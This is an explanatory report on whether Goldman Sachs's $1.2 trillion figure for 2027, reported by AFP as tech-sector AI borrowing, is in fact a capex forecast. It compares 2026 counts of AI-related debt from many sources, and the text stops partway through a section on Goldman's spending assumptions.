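# Goldman Sachs's forecast of tech-sector AI borrowing in 2027

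## What did AFP report, and what do its terms mean?

In early October 2026, the news agency AFP reported that the US investment bank Goldman Sachs had forecast $1.2 trillion of tech-sector AI borrowing in 2027. AI models run in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers and specialised chips. The biggest owners of data centers long paid for them mainly out of their own earnings, but in 2025 they also began to sell bonds on a large scale. Analysts at Goldman and other banks have since tried to estimate how much more these companies will borrow.

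AFP's story, *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*, ran on 6 October in Hürriyet Daily News and The Straits Times (2026). It reported that tech-sector borrowing had gone from "next to nothing" in 2024 to around $500 billion in the nine months since January 2026, as Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others raised money for chips, servers and data centers. The next sentence reads, "Goldman Sachs expects a further ramp-up in 2027, to $1.2 trillion."

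AFP cited no Goldman document or author and did not define its terms. Its readers cannot tell which companies make up the "tech sector", whether the $500 billion covers bank loans or only bonds, or who did the counting. AFP's wording presents the $1.2 trillion as borrowing. However, *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives the same number as Goldman's forecast of what five companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2027, so spending and borrowing need separate definitions. Figures like these also change easily when repeated. The AI-generated summary above the text in The Straits Times says the companies borrowed $500 billion "since 2024", whereas AFP gave the period as nine months.

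### How a large company pays for a data center

The simplest source of funding is cash from operations, meaning what customers pay minus the cost of running the business. In December 2025, Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* reported that the data center giants other than Oracle still paid for their expansion mostly with this cash.

A company can also sell bonds. Investors such as insurers and pension funds give the company money now, and it promises to pay them interest each year and repay the full sum on a set date, perhaps five or thirty years away. A loan serves the same purpose, but the company negotiates it with a bank or a small group of lenders. Azhar, Anand and Bautzer (2026) mention two cases in *Wall Street banks see AI 'super cycle' set to boost deals, financing*: a $520 million credit line from Bank of America to OpenAI, and a package of roughly $13 billion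 that Meta was working on with two banks for a data center in El Paso, Texas.

When a technology company leases a data center, it pays rent to a developer, which often borrows the money to build it. dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt* (2026) lists leases alongside construction lending and debt secured on equipment, and points out that a company's visible borrowing therefore understates what it has committed to pay. Finally, a company can sell new shares. It never has to repay that money, but its existing owners end up with a smaller part of the business. Azhar and colleagues describe AI-related share sales of $86 billion by SpaceX and $26.5 billion by the chipmaker SK Hynix.

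In Goldman Sachs' August 2026 podcast *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), Amanda Lynam, the bank's head of credit strategy research, explained why companies with plenty of cash borrow. She said their capital spending was fast approaching their operating cash flow, and they were getting ahead of an investment cycle that would last for years. She described a "waterfall of capital", in which they draw on debt markets, share sales and their own cash flow in turn until each runs short. They also had little debt for their size, she said, so they could add a good deal more and still borrow on good terms. She thought that even at a slightly higher cost of capital, the investment would probably still meet the companies' own targets for returns, though they have yet to earn those returns.

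### One company, several totals

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers in one year. Its operations bring in $65 billion of cash, and it borrows the other $35 billion.

Its capital expenditure, or capex, is $100 billion. Capex is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips, wherever the money comes from. The full amount counts as capex in the year of purchase, but the company's profit statement spreads the cost over the asset's life. For example, a $50,000 server that lasts five years reduces profit by $10,000 a year.

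Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, here $65 billion minus $100 billion, or minus $35 billion. The company must get the missing $35 billion from lenders, shareholders or its savings. It can still be profitable, because accountants deduct only one year's share of the servers' cost from each year's profit. According to 中财网, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since it went public.

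A newspaper headline about this company could accurately give either its $100 billion of capex or its $35 billion of borrowing. Adding the two would count the $35 billion twice, because the borrowed money pays for part of the capex. Capex alone isn't enough to work out the borrowing. The table below keeps capex and operating cash fixed and changes only how the company arranges its money.

| What the company does | Its capex | Its own borrowing | All borrowing for its AI needs |
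|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows exactly what it lacks | $100 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| Sells $10 billion of new shares as well | $100 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Borrows early and keeps $15 billion in the bank | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Borrows what it lacks, and also rents a data center that a developer built with $20 billion of debt | $100 billion | $35 billion | $55 billion |

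Issuance is the amount of new debt that a company sells in a period. If a company sells $40 billion of bonds in a year and uses $5 billion of the proceeds to repay old bonds that fall due, its gross issuance is $40 billion and its net issuance is $35 billion. Net issuance shows how much the company's debt has grown, while gross issuance shows how much debt the banks had to place with investors, some of whom had just received the $5 billion repayment.

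Investment-grade debt has a credit rating of BBB- or higher (Baa3 on the scale of the rating agency Moody's), and debt rated lower is called high yield, or junk. BBB- is nine steps below the top rating, AAA. A company with an A rating would have to fall five steps for its bonds to become junk, which many funds have rules against holding. Lynam said all the hyperscalers had investment-grade ratings in August 2026.

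The spread is the extra yield on a company's bond over a government bond of similar length, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the US Treasury pays 5 percent and the company pays 5.8 percent, the spread is 80 basis points. On $35 billion of bonds, that spread costs the company $280 million a year. The rates in AFP's story, such as more than 7 percent for Meta, are total yields, so they partly reflect what the US government pays to borrow.

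A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on a very large scale. Goldman's capex forecasts use the term for five companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Other counts include different companies, which changes the totals. Lynam put the hyperscalers' debt issuance for 2026, up to early August, at $194 billion. A few weeks earlier, 赵, in *AI债务泡沫要破了* ("The AI debt bubble is about to burst"), had cited a Wall Street Journal count of about $244 billion for six "hyperscalers", which left out Microsoft and included SpaceX and the chip designer Nvidia.

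### Who speaks for Goldman

The phrase "Goldman Sachs expects" can refer to the work of several groups, which study different things and report to different parts of the bank.

Equity analysts estimate individual companies' sales, cash flow and capex. Equity strategists study the stock market and advise investors on what to hold. Credit strategists such as Lynam do the equivalent for debt, estimating how much companies will issue, in which markets and at what spread. Economists forecast growth, inflation and interest rates, and sometimes comment on corporate finance too. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs, for example, told Axios that the reliance on cash "could change going forward", recalling the rise in debt in the late 1990s. This division of labour dates back to at least the 1970s. In George-Joseph (2025), *The History of GS Research*, the economist Gary Wenglowski recalls touring clients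 from that decade on with the strategist Lee Cooperman. Wenglowski would describe the economy, and Cooperman would tell clients how to invest in light of it.

The trading and sales desks, which are outside the research division, deal with investors every day and send them notes on the market. Zach Ablon, who joined Lynam on the podcast, runs the credit sales desk. The asset management arm, which is separate from both, invests clients' money and publishes its own views.

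These groups can publish different numbers without contradicting one another, often because the scope differs. Lynam gave $194 billion for the hyperscalers and, in the same conversation, nearly $500 billion for all AI-related debt in 2026 so far, which includes the rest of the industry. In her forecasts, she treated project finance separately. In project finance, lenders lend to a separate legal entity that owns, say, one data center, and are repaid from its income. A forecast of the hyperscalers' direct borrowing leaves out this debt, but a forecast for the whole industry should include it.

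The date also matters, because one group's forecast depends on another's. Lynam's team takes capex estimates from the equity analysts and predicts what percentage of that spending debt will cover. She said she preferred this to a fixed dollar amount because the capex estimates kept rising. If analysts raise the invented company's capex forecast from $100 billion to $120 billion and the debt share stays at 35 percent, the borrowing forecast rises from $35 billion to $42 billion, even though nobody's view of credit has changed. Recent revisions have been far larger. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, told analysts in July 2026 that the projection for data center capex in 2027 had risen from around $700 billion to $1.3 trillion since the previous November, as Azhar and colleagues reported.

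Press accounts tend to attribute all these people's views to Goldman as a whole. The article by 赵 draws on a Goldman bond trader, the head of derivatives trading, Lynam and the equity research team, but its headline says "Goldman" has publicly admitted that the market is near its limit. Goldman's disclaimer to the podcast says that the opinions in it may not be those of the institution. AFP's "Goldman Sachs expects" might be based on any of these sources, and the $1.2 trillion would mean something somewhat different depending on which one it was.

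### Goldman's stake in the borrowing

Goldman also earns money when companies borrow. A bank that underwrites a bond sale helps to set the terms, finds buyers and takes a fee. A fee of half a percent on a $10 billion sale would be $50 million. According to Goldman Sachs' *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Results Presentation* (2026), the bank made a record $1.032 billion from debt underwriting that quarter, 75 percent more than a year earlier.

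It is unclear how much of that rise came from AI. Goldman attributed it mainly to leveraged finance, which is lending to companies that already carry a lot of debt, and to asset-backed deals. Both categories can include data centers, but a company like Microsoft would not normally sell its bonds in either. Debt underwriting made up only about 5 percent of the bank's revenue for the quarter, and the pipeline of such work had shrunk significantly since March.

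Goldman's larger interest is in all the business that comes with a deal. PYMNTS's *Goldman's $20 Billion Quarter Powered by Banking's New AI Flywheel* describes how one AI transaction can bring the bank fees for advice, raising the money, managing the client's risks and looking after investments afterwards. David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, said in July that an "AI capex super cycle" called for every kind of financing, though he acknowledged that companies might rethink their spending as they learned how much computing they needed. The Decoder's *Tech giants take on record debt to finance the AI race*, citing The Information, names Goldman among the banks behind an $18 billion loan for a data center in New Mexico, part of OpenAI's Stargate project.

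Regulators have dealt with this kind of conflict before. George-Joseph recounts that they alleged ten large banks, including Goldman, had let their investment bankers improperly pressure research analysts between 1999 and 2001, as the dot-com boom peaked and ended. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Goldman agreed in the settlement to separate the two groups physically, to stop tying analysts' pay to investment banking revenue and to disclose on the first page of each research report whether it did business with the companies concerned. Those commitments covered equity research, which produces the capex forecasts, while the debt forecasts come from credit strategists.

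The forecasts may still be right. Ablon warned on the podcast that investors were tiring of AI debt, which bankers who want to arrange more of it have little reason to say. By the end of the second quarter, he said, only about half as many insurers were placing large orders for the longest AI bonds as in the first. But the bank profits from a borrowing boom, so its estimate of the boom's size isn't enough on its own. An unsourced figure attributed to it needs checking against the companies' own accounts and estimates from people who do not arrange the deals.

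## How much had tech companies borrowed for AI by late 2026?

In October and November 2026, estimates of the year's AI borrowing ranged from about $230 billion to more than $680 billion. The low figures cover bonds that five hyperscalers sold in their own names. The high figures also include loans, project finance, and borrowing by chipmakers, data center developers and others. The estimates differ mostly because they count different kinds of borrowing and end on different dates, though the published definitions don't explain every gap.

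### Bonds from the hyperscalers

Lynam's $194 billion covers debt the five companies issued worldwide. 中财网 dates the figure to the first half of the year, so it was about a month old when she gave it on the August podcast. *人工智慧領域高達五千億美元的借貸狂潮正在與Uncle Sam爭奪債券買家* (2026), on the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, gives the same total from Reuters, which used data from the market data company LSEG. Reuters counted only Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, up to early July, so the two totals can match only if Microsoft, the fifth company, sold few bonds or none.

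The fund manager Vanguard counted only $132 billion for the same five companies, even though its count ran until 31 July, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* (2026). The most likely reason is that Vanguard counted only US dollar bonds, since it compared its total with the supply of US investment-grade bonds. The hyperscalers also borrowed in sterling, yen, and Canadian and Australian dollars. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman, put the US dollar share of their 2026 borrowing at about 80 percent, as 卜 (2026) reported in *高盛警告* ("Goldman warns"). Eighty percent of $194 billion is $155 billion, which would explain a little over half of the gap but leave $23 billion with no obvious explanation.

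Totals that include more companies are higher. The data and ratings company S&P Global had counted $225 billion of bonds from hyperscalers and "related entities" such as Nvidia by the end of July, according to *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's total was $244 billion, which included Nvidia and SpaceX but not Microsoft. This appears consistent with Goldman's $194 billion. cnyes mentions $75 billion of bonds from Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon together, and a $25 billion sale by Amazon. If that sale was Amazon's part of the $75 billion, Nvidia and SpaceX sold the other $50 billion, and adding this to Goldman's figure gives $244 billion.

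In September, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan put the debt issuance of the five hyperscalers and Nvidia at roughly $320 billion. He included debt issued by special-purpose vehicles for data center leases, which they repay from a tech company's rent. S&P counted similar companies but left such debt out, so it probably accounts for much of the $95 billion gap between the two estimates. Cembalest's figure also covered about a month more of borrowing.

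Amazon was the largest borrower in the group. On 30 November, 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* (2026) put its bond sales for the year at about $63 billion, compared with $45 billion for Alphabet and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. In July, 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) had put Amazon's at about $53 billion and Alphabet's at $20 billion.

The November amounts add up to $158 billion, which is too low for a worldwide total, because the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities had already counted $228.8 billion for the five hyperscalers by 8 October. That count comes from a machine-written summary of Tianfeng's research, 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026). The November amounts probably leave out bonds in other currencies, as Vanguard's total seems to.

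### Debt from the whole industry

By 22 July, Goldman had counted $489 billion of AI-related debt. Hyperscalers had directly borrowed only about 40 percent of it, so other borrowers had raised nearly $300 billion. On the podcast, Lynam said these borrowers use high-yield bonds, leveraged loans, and project finance for data centers and chips.

Bloomberg's total was lower than Goldman's, although it came almost three months later. *Giganții tehnologici se împrumută cu sute de miliarde de dolari pentru AI* (2026), published by Romania's Capital, cites Bloomberg's October figure of about $450 billion of debt financing for AI infrastructure. Bloomberg must have used a narrower definition than Goldman, perhaps leaving out debt that AI companies raised for purposes other than data centers and chips.

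The total is lower still when only bonds are counted. At the end of October, 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026) reported that hyperscalers and data center developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds since January. They accounted for about a third of the year's growth in global bond issuance by companies, financial institutions and governments.

The Federal Reserve published the highest of the main counts in its November *Financial Stability Report*, more than $680 billion of new debt tied to "advanced computing" by October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This debt includes project finance and structured credit, meaning securities that pay investors from a pool of loans or leases, according to 樊 (2026, *美联储重磅报告*). The Fed counted private securities resold to large institutions under US Rule 144A, but not those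 placed directly with a few investors, according to EconoTimes (2026, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*).

The latest total is $599 billion at the end of November, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), which doesn't say who compiled the data. Investment-grade companies issued most of the debt, followed by borrowers in the markets for high-yield bonds, leveraged loans and private debt. About $80 billion of the total dates from November, so this count was about $519 billion at the end of October, when the Fed's was already above $680 billion. The gap at that date was at least $160 billion, about twice the difference between the published totals. Project finance may explain part of the gap.

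| Who counted | Counted up to | Borrowers | Kinds of debt | Currencies | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 31 July | Five hyperscalers | Bonds | Probably US dollars only | $132 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | Mid-year | Five hyperscalers | Investment-grade bonds | All | $194 billion |
| S&P Global | Late July | Hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia | Bonds | Not stated | $225 billion |
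| Tianfeng Securities | 8 October | Five hyperscalers | Bonds | Not stated | $229 billion |
| JPMorgan | September | Five hyperscalers and Nvidia | Company debt and data center lease vehicles | Not stated | About $320 billion |
| 金融界 (compiler unnamed) | Late October | Hyperscalers and data center developers | Bonds | All | Nearly $368 billion |
| Bloomberg | 12 October | Companies building AI infrastructure | Debt financing | Not stated | About $450 billion |
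| Goldman Sachs | 22 July | Whole AI industry | Bonds, loans and other debt | All | $489 billion |
| 金融界 (compiler unnamed) | 29 November | Whole AI industry | Bonds, leveraged loans, private debt | All | $599 billion |
| Federal Reserve | October | Borrowers for advanced computing | Public and some private debt, structured credit, project finance | Not stated | Over $680 billion |

Some published figures exceed $1 trillion because they include all the debt that borrowers still owe, including what they raised in earlier years. The Fed put outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion.

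All the totals in the table are for issuance, apparently gross. For the hyperscalers, gross and net issuance are close. According to 中财网, their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024. Goldman's $108 billion for 2025 and Tianfeng's $229 billion for 2026 add up to $337 billion, excluding the bond sales of late October and November, so very little of the money can have gone to repay old bonds.

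### The count behind AFP's $500 billion

AFP's figure of around $500 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is far too high for the hyperscalers alone, so it must cover the wider industry. Two other counts are close to that figure.

One count is Goldman's. The bank spoke of "nearly $500 billion" in August, and AFP named Goldman in its next sentence. But Goldman's count had already reached $489 billion by 22 July, so it should have been well past $500 billion by the end of September, unless the industry almost stopped borrowing for two months.

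The other possible source of AFP's figure is the count that reached $599 billion in November. That count stood at $519 billion at the end of October, so a total of around $500 billion a month earlier is plausible if companies borrowed little in October. It fits AFP's dates better than Goldman's summer figure does, though AFP may still have used the summer figure without updating it. Either way, the number includes much more than the bonds of Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, the companies AFP named.

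### Was it "next to nothing" in 2024?

Vanguard's figures, which Chief Investment Officer published, follow the same five companies over seven years.

| Year | Bonds sold by the five hyperscalers | Share of US investment-grade supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 billion | 4% |
| 2021 | $41.7 billion | 4% |
| 2022 | $47.9 billion | 6% |
| 2023 | $17.2 billion | 2% |
| 2024 | $20.1 billion | 2% |
| 2025 | $93.3 billion | 6% |
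| 2026, to 31 July | $132 billion | 11% |

The companies sold $20.1 billion of bonds in 2024, less than half as much as in 2020, and not all of that money was for AI. Ablon said on the podcast that AI-related borrowers issued $10 billion of investment-grade debt in 2024, about 1 percent of the market's supply. AFP's "next to nothing" is therefore a fair description for the hyperscalers.

Borrowing across the industry grew very fast, but it didn't start from nothing. The Fed counted $130 billion of advanced computing debt in 2023, a year before AFP's starting point. On the Fed's measure, borrowing in the first ten months of 2026 was about five times the 2023 total. AFP appears to have compared the hyperscalers' borrowing in 2024 with the whole industry's in 2026, which exaggerates the growth.

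Goldman estimated industry-wide borrowing in 2025 at $322 billion, according to cnyes, while the figure for that year in the count that later reached $599 billion was $226 billion. Growth rates for 2026 also depend heavily on which months of 2025 they are measured against. The 973.7 percent increase to $225 billion that S&P reported implies only about $21 billion in the same part of 2025. The hyperscalers sold much more than that over the full year, so most of their 2025 bonds must have come in the second half.

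Estimates of bond market share vary for similar reasons. Ablon put AI-related debt at about 18 percent of investment-grade issuance in 2026, while Vanguard put the five hyperscalers' share at 11 percent. The Fed's estimate is about 31 percent, up from less than 6 percent in 2023, but it excludes banks and other financial companies. The three largest issuers in the US investment-grade market are banks, so excluding them makes the tech companies' share look much larger.

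### Goldman's forecast for 2026 and the November bond sales

In July, Goldman expected the five hyperscalers to issue about $250 billion of bonds in 2026, enough to cover roughly a third of their capex. They had already sold $194 billion, so Goldman was predicting a sharp slowdown, to about $56 billion in the second half of the year.

In his September note, Papai also predicted a quiet fourth quarter, with just one more senior bond sale by a hyperscaler and a few data center deals. He thought it would be the quietest period since the AI buildout began, with about half the issuance of any comparable earlier period.

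Borrowing initially slowed after June. Tianfeng's total as of 8 October is only $35 billion higher than Goldman's for the first half, or about $11 billion a month, compared with $32 billion a month from January to June. The two firms may have counted somewhat differently, but not by enough to hide a drop of that size.

The lull in borrowing ended on 29 October. Over the next week, four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion, or roughly $67 billion in total, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026). The industry had borrowed $80 billion in November by the 29th, more than in any other month of 2026 except June, when it borrowed $115 billion.

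Those sales very probably took the hyperscalers past Goldman's forecast of $250 billion, since they were only $21 billion short of it in Tianfeng's October total. If all four of Moltzen's borrowers were hyperscalers, the five hyperscalers had sold about $296 billion by 5 November, 18 percent more than Goldman expected for the whole year. EconoTimes gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the same companies, which matches the totals before and after that week. The higher figure would be 39 percent of the $750 billion that Goldman estimated in July for their 2026 capex, compared with 33 percent for the $250 billion forecast.

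S&P's estimate, by contrast, may have been too high. In July it said that hyperscalers and related companies were on pace to borrow $400 billion in 2026. Adding $50 billion for Nvidia and SpaceX to the $296 billion gives $346 billion, with less than two months of the year left.

The companies returned to the market so soon partly because they were spending more cash than their operations brought in. In the quarter to September, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion of cash, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, Moltzen reported. That left a shortfall of about $35 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative again, at minus $9.1 billion.

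This also changes how large a "further ramp-up" to $1.2 trillion would be. AFP compared nine months of 2026 with all of 2027, which makes borrowing appear to grow by a factor of 2.4. If December brings as much borrowing as November, the industry-wide total will rise from $599 billion to nearly $680 billion by the end of the year, and $1.2 trillion would be about 1.8 times as much. For the five hyperscalers alone, $1.2 trillion would be roughly four times the $296 billion they may have sold by early November.

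## Is the $1.2 trillion a forecast of borrowing or of spending?

The $1.2 trillion is probably a forecast of spending. In July and again in late September 2026, Goldman forecast about that much capex for the five hyperscalers in 2027, and its known forecasts of borrowing were all much smaller. But AFP presented the figure as borrowing, and neither AFP nor Goldman is known to have explained it. The number could still be borrowing, since a very broad count of AI debt could also come close to $1.2 trillion.

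### Where the number appeared before October

On 29 July, 中财网 reported that Goldman expected the five companies' capital spending to approach $1.2 trillion in 2027. Goldman expected debt to cover 35 percent of that spending, or about $400 billion of investment-grade bonds worldwide. The $400 billion excluded leases, off-balance-sheet debt raised with partners, and borrowing by the rest of the AI industry.

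On 25 September, Bloomberg reported a similar spending forecast by Goldman strategists under Ryan Hammond. Hammond's team put the same companies' 2027 capex at $1.2 trillion, compared with a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to an Arabic version of the story in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). Two days later, the Dubai newspaper البيان ran an agency report of the forecast, *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026), whose headline describes the $1.2 trillion as spending. AFP's story came out on 6 October.

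Goldman's borrowing forecast appears to depend on the same $1.2 trillion. An undated summary by 华尔街见闻, *高盛：AI不缺钱，私募市场还有4.5万亿美元弹药*, gives the bank's forecast for hyperscaler bond sales in 2027 as $420 billion. That is exactly $1.2 trillion multiplied by the 35 percent share that Lynam gave on the Goldman Sachs podcast. A reader of Goldman's work on AI debt could therefore have seen $1.2 trillion there as the spending that the debt would partly fund.

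| Reported in 2026 | Who at Goldman | What the forecast for 2027 covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Not named | Capex of the five hyperscalers | Nearly $1.2 trillion |
| 29 July | Not named | Investment-grade bonds of the five hyperscalers | About $400 billion |
| August | Lynam, credit strategy | Project finance and data center deals | $300 billion |
| September | Papai, credit trading | Bonds of hyperscalers and chipmakers | About $340 billion |
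| 25 September | Hammond, strategy | Capex of the five hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion |
| 6 October | Not named | Tech-sector borrowing, in AFP's wording | $1.2 trillion |

A search found no Goldman forecast from before 6 October of $1.2 trillion in debt. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the search was limited and Goldman sends some of its research only to clients.

AFP also publishes in French and other languages, and a version that used the word for "investment" or "debt" in the Goldman sentence might settle the question. No French version has turned up, and the other languages have not yet been searched. The English copies in Hürriyet Daily News and The Straits Times give the figure in the same way. Both ran the day AFP published the story, so they would not show a later correction, and it is unknown whether AFP issued one.

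### A spending forecast in a paragraph about debt

AFP's sentence about Goldman refers to a predicted "further ramp-up" but doesn't say what will ramp up. Readers will assume it means borrowing, because the previous sentence is about borrowing. If AFP had cut a line about capex from between the two sentences, the result would look much like the published text. There is no evidence of such a cut, but a single one would be enough to make a forecast of spending read as a forecast of borrowing.

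A journalist writing about debt also had a reason to use Hammond's note, because his team pointed out that the hyperscalers' capex now exceeded their cash from operations, which increased their need to borrow and sell shares. The journalist could easily have taken the $1.2 trillion from that discussion without mentioning that debt would pay for only part of that amount.

AFP appears to have compared the hyperscalers' borrowing in 2024 with the whole industry's in 2026, so it would not be very surprising if a third figure measured something different from both.

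A weaker clue is AFP's statement, later in the story, that the AI sector was expected to borrow more in 2026, after inflation, than US railroad companies did during the 19th-century boom. Hammond's team had also mentioned the railroads, writing that on consensus estimates, capex in 2027 would be a larger share of GDP than in any technology investment cycle since the railroad expansion of the late 1800s. AFP may have drawn on this note, but railroads are an obvious comparison for any investment boom. AFP's comparison was about borrowing and also mentioned cable operators, so it may equally have come from a separate study of debt, perhaps one with its own forecast for 2027.

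The case that the $1.2 trillion is spending is much stronger if AFP's "tech sector" means the companies it named, such as Google and Meta. The five hyperscalers would have to pay for all of their forecast 2027 capex with debt to borrow that much. Goldman expected them to borrow about a third of that amount, and Lynam said the debt-financed share would peak that year, at 35 percent.

Her estimate of how much debt the companies could carry also suggests that the $1.2 trillion is spending. She thought they could add roughly $2 trillion in total and still have reasonable debt levels for investment-grade companies. Goldman almost certainly did not forecast that they would use 60 percent of that in a single year while the cash from their operations went unspent or to other purposes.

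If AFP's figure is capex, the increase is also less steep than it looks. الاقتصادية reported that the five companies were on course to spend $800 billion in 2026, so $1.2 trillion would be about 50% more.

### Could it be a count of all AI debt?

The best reason to take AFP literally is the $500 billion figure in the previous sentence. Since that figure must cover the whole industry, a forecast on the same basis would include borrowing by chipmakers, data center developers and neoclouds, which are smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. It would count loans, private credit and project finance as well as bonds.

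AI-related debt across the whole industry could plausibly reach $1.2 trillion. If hyperscalers kept the 40 percent share that 中财网 reported in July, $400 billion to $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds would put the total at $1 trillion to $1.05 trillion. If their share fell to 35 percent, $420 billion of bonds would put it at $1.2 trillion.

In that case the other borrowers would have to raise $780 billion. They had raised nearly $300 billion by 22 July, or around $530 billion at an annual rate, so they would need to borrow about 50% more than that in 2027. Goldman expected faster growth from the hyperscalers, with their bond sales rising from $250 billion to at least $400 billion.

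However, Goldman isn't known to have published this calculation. According to 华尔街见闻, the amounts it did publish are $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds and $300 billion of project finance, or $720 billion in total. Other borrowing, such as junk bonds sold by neoclouds, would have to make up the remaining $480 billion. Goldman expected plenty of activity in those markets, but no known forecast from before October gives an amount.

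Two November figures add up to nearly $1.3 trillion, which is closer to AFP's $1.2 trillion. Goldman forecast $740 billion of AI debt in 2027, and project finance was estimated at $545 billion. Both figures appeared after AFP's story, so AFP could have used them only if it had seen earlier versions. They may also overlap, since a count of AI debt can include project finance. If the $740 billion was meant to cover the whole industry, Goldman's November forecast was still $460 billion below AFP's number.

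Other combinations also come to about $1.2 trillion. For example, the $500 billion borrowed in the first nine months of 2026 plus the $720 billion forecast for 2027 makes $1.22 trillion. A sum that matches AFP's number is weak evidence that Goldman calculated it that way, because there are so many partly overlapping figures to combine.

Goldman's asset management arm published a lower estimate in December. It projected global AI investment of $1.8 trillion and related debt issuance that could exceed $600 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026). The debt figure may refer to 2026, since one count for that year had already reached $599 billion by the end of November. Still, the projected debt is about a third of the projected investment, close to the 35 percent in Lynam's forecast.

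### Is $1.2 trillion too large for the bond market?

Goldman later predicted, on 18 November, that net supply in the US investment-grade bond market would be $1.15 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026). That total covers companies of every kind, from banks to drugmakers, yet it is smaller than AFP's $1.2 trillion figure for the tech sector alone. The later forecast might therefore seem to rule out $1.2 trillion of AI debt.

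The comparison would cast doubt on AFP's $1.2 trillion if that figure counted only new investment-grade bonds sold in the United States, but it is much weaker evidence against a global count of all AI debt. The $1.15 trillion is also net of repayments, while the counts of AI debt appear to be gross. If AI companies sold $600 billion of bonds and repaid none, while all other companies sold $500 billion and repaid $700 billion, net supply for the whole market would be $400 billion, less than AI companies alone sold. Goldman's gross forecast for the US investment-grade market is $2.4 trillion, twice AFP's figure.

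AI borrowers would also sell much of their debt in other markets. The same outlook includes forecasts of $375 billion of high-yield bonds in the United States, as well as €900 billion of investment-grade and €130 billion of high-yield bonds in Europe. Together with the $2.4 trillion, these come to roughly $3.9 trillion, so AI borrowers would account for about 30 percent of the four markets if they raised $1.2 trillion there. Their share would be smaller if they also used bank loans and private credit, which the $3.9 trillion excludes.

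A share of that size would be high but possible. Chris Della Fave of the fundraising advisory firm Post Oak Group told AFP that AI already accounted for 25 percent of all corporate bond issuance, up from 4 percent two years earlier. The bond market forecast therefore makes $1.2 trillion of direct hyperscaler borrowing look even less likely, but it does not rule out $1.2 trillion of debt across the industry.

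### A note that only clients saw

AFP may also have taken the number from a Goldman note that never became public. Bloomberg reported the note containing Hammond's forecast, and the Chinese press reported Papai's, but other notes may have had no such coverage.

People at Goldman also work with quite different numbers. 卜 reported that Papai assumed hyperscaler capex of about $930 billion in 2027, a midpoint between the forecasts of Goldman's research division and Bloomberg. Papai called his $340 billion estimate for bond sales a rough extrapolation, not an official Goldman forecast. It also left out data center deals and structured chip financing (such as loans secured on the chips), which he thought could exceed $100 billion. A colleague who included these and assumed higher capex would have arrived at a much larger total.

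Even if AFP found the $1.2 trillion in an unpublished note, that note could have forecast industry-wide debt, which would make AFP's wording accurate, or it could have been another capex forecast.

If the note was about debt, it gave the same figure that Bloomberg had just reported for capex. That would not be a remarkable coincidence, because any forecast between $1.15 trillion and $1.25 trillion rounds to $1.2 trillion, and a broad count of borrowing could well fall in that range. But no such note has surfaced, whereas Goldman's $1.2 trillion spending forecast was in the news less than two weeks before AFP's story.

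## What does Goldman assume about spending on AI infrastructure?

In July 2026, Goldman forecast that the five hyperscalers' capex would nearly triple in two years, from about $405 billion in 2025 to about $750 billion in 2026 and almost $1.2 trillion in 2027. By late September the bank expected about $800 billion for 2026, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026), and $1.2 trillion for 2027. The same companies spent only $97 billion in 2020 and $241 billion in 2024, according to the Vanguard data in Chief Investment Officer.

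### Why Goldman expected more than other analysts

In June, Ryan Hammond's team argued that Wall Street's estimates of tech giants' capital spending in 2027 were too low. 龙's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* puts the consensus at $920 billion, Hammond's base case at $1.1 trillion, and his most optimistic case at $1.4 trillion. The consensus implied that growth would fall from 84 percent in 2026 to 22 percent in 2027, while Hammond's base case implied 45 percent growth in 2027 and his most optimistic case 89 percent.

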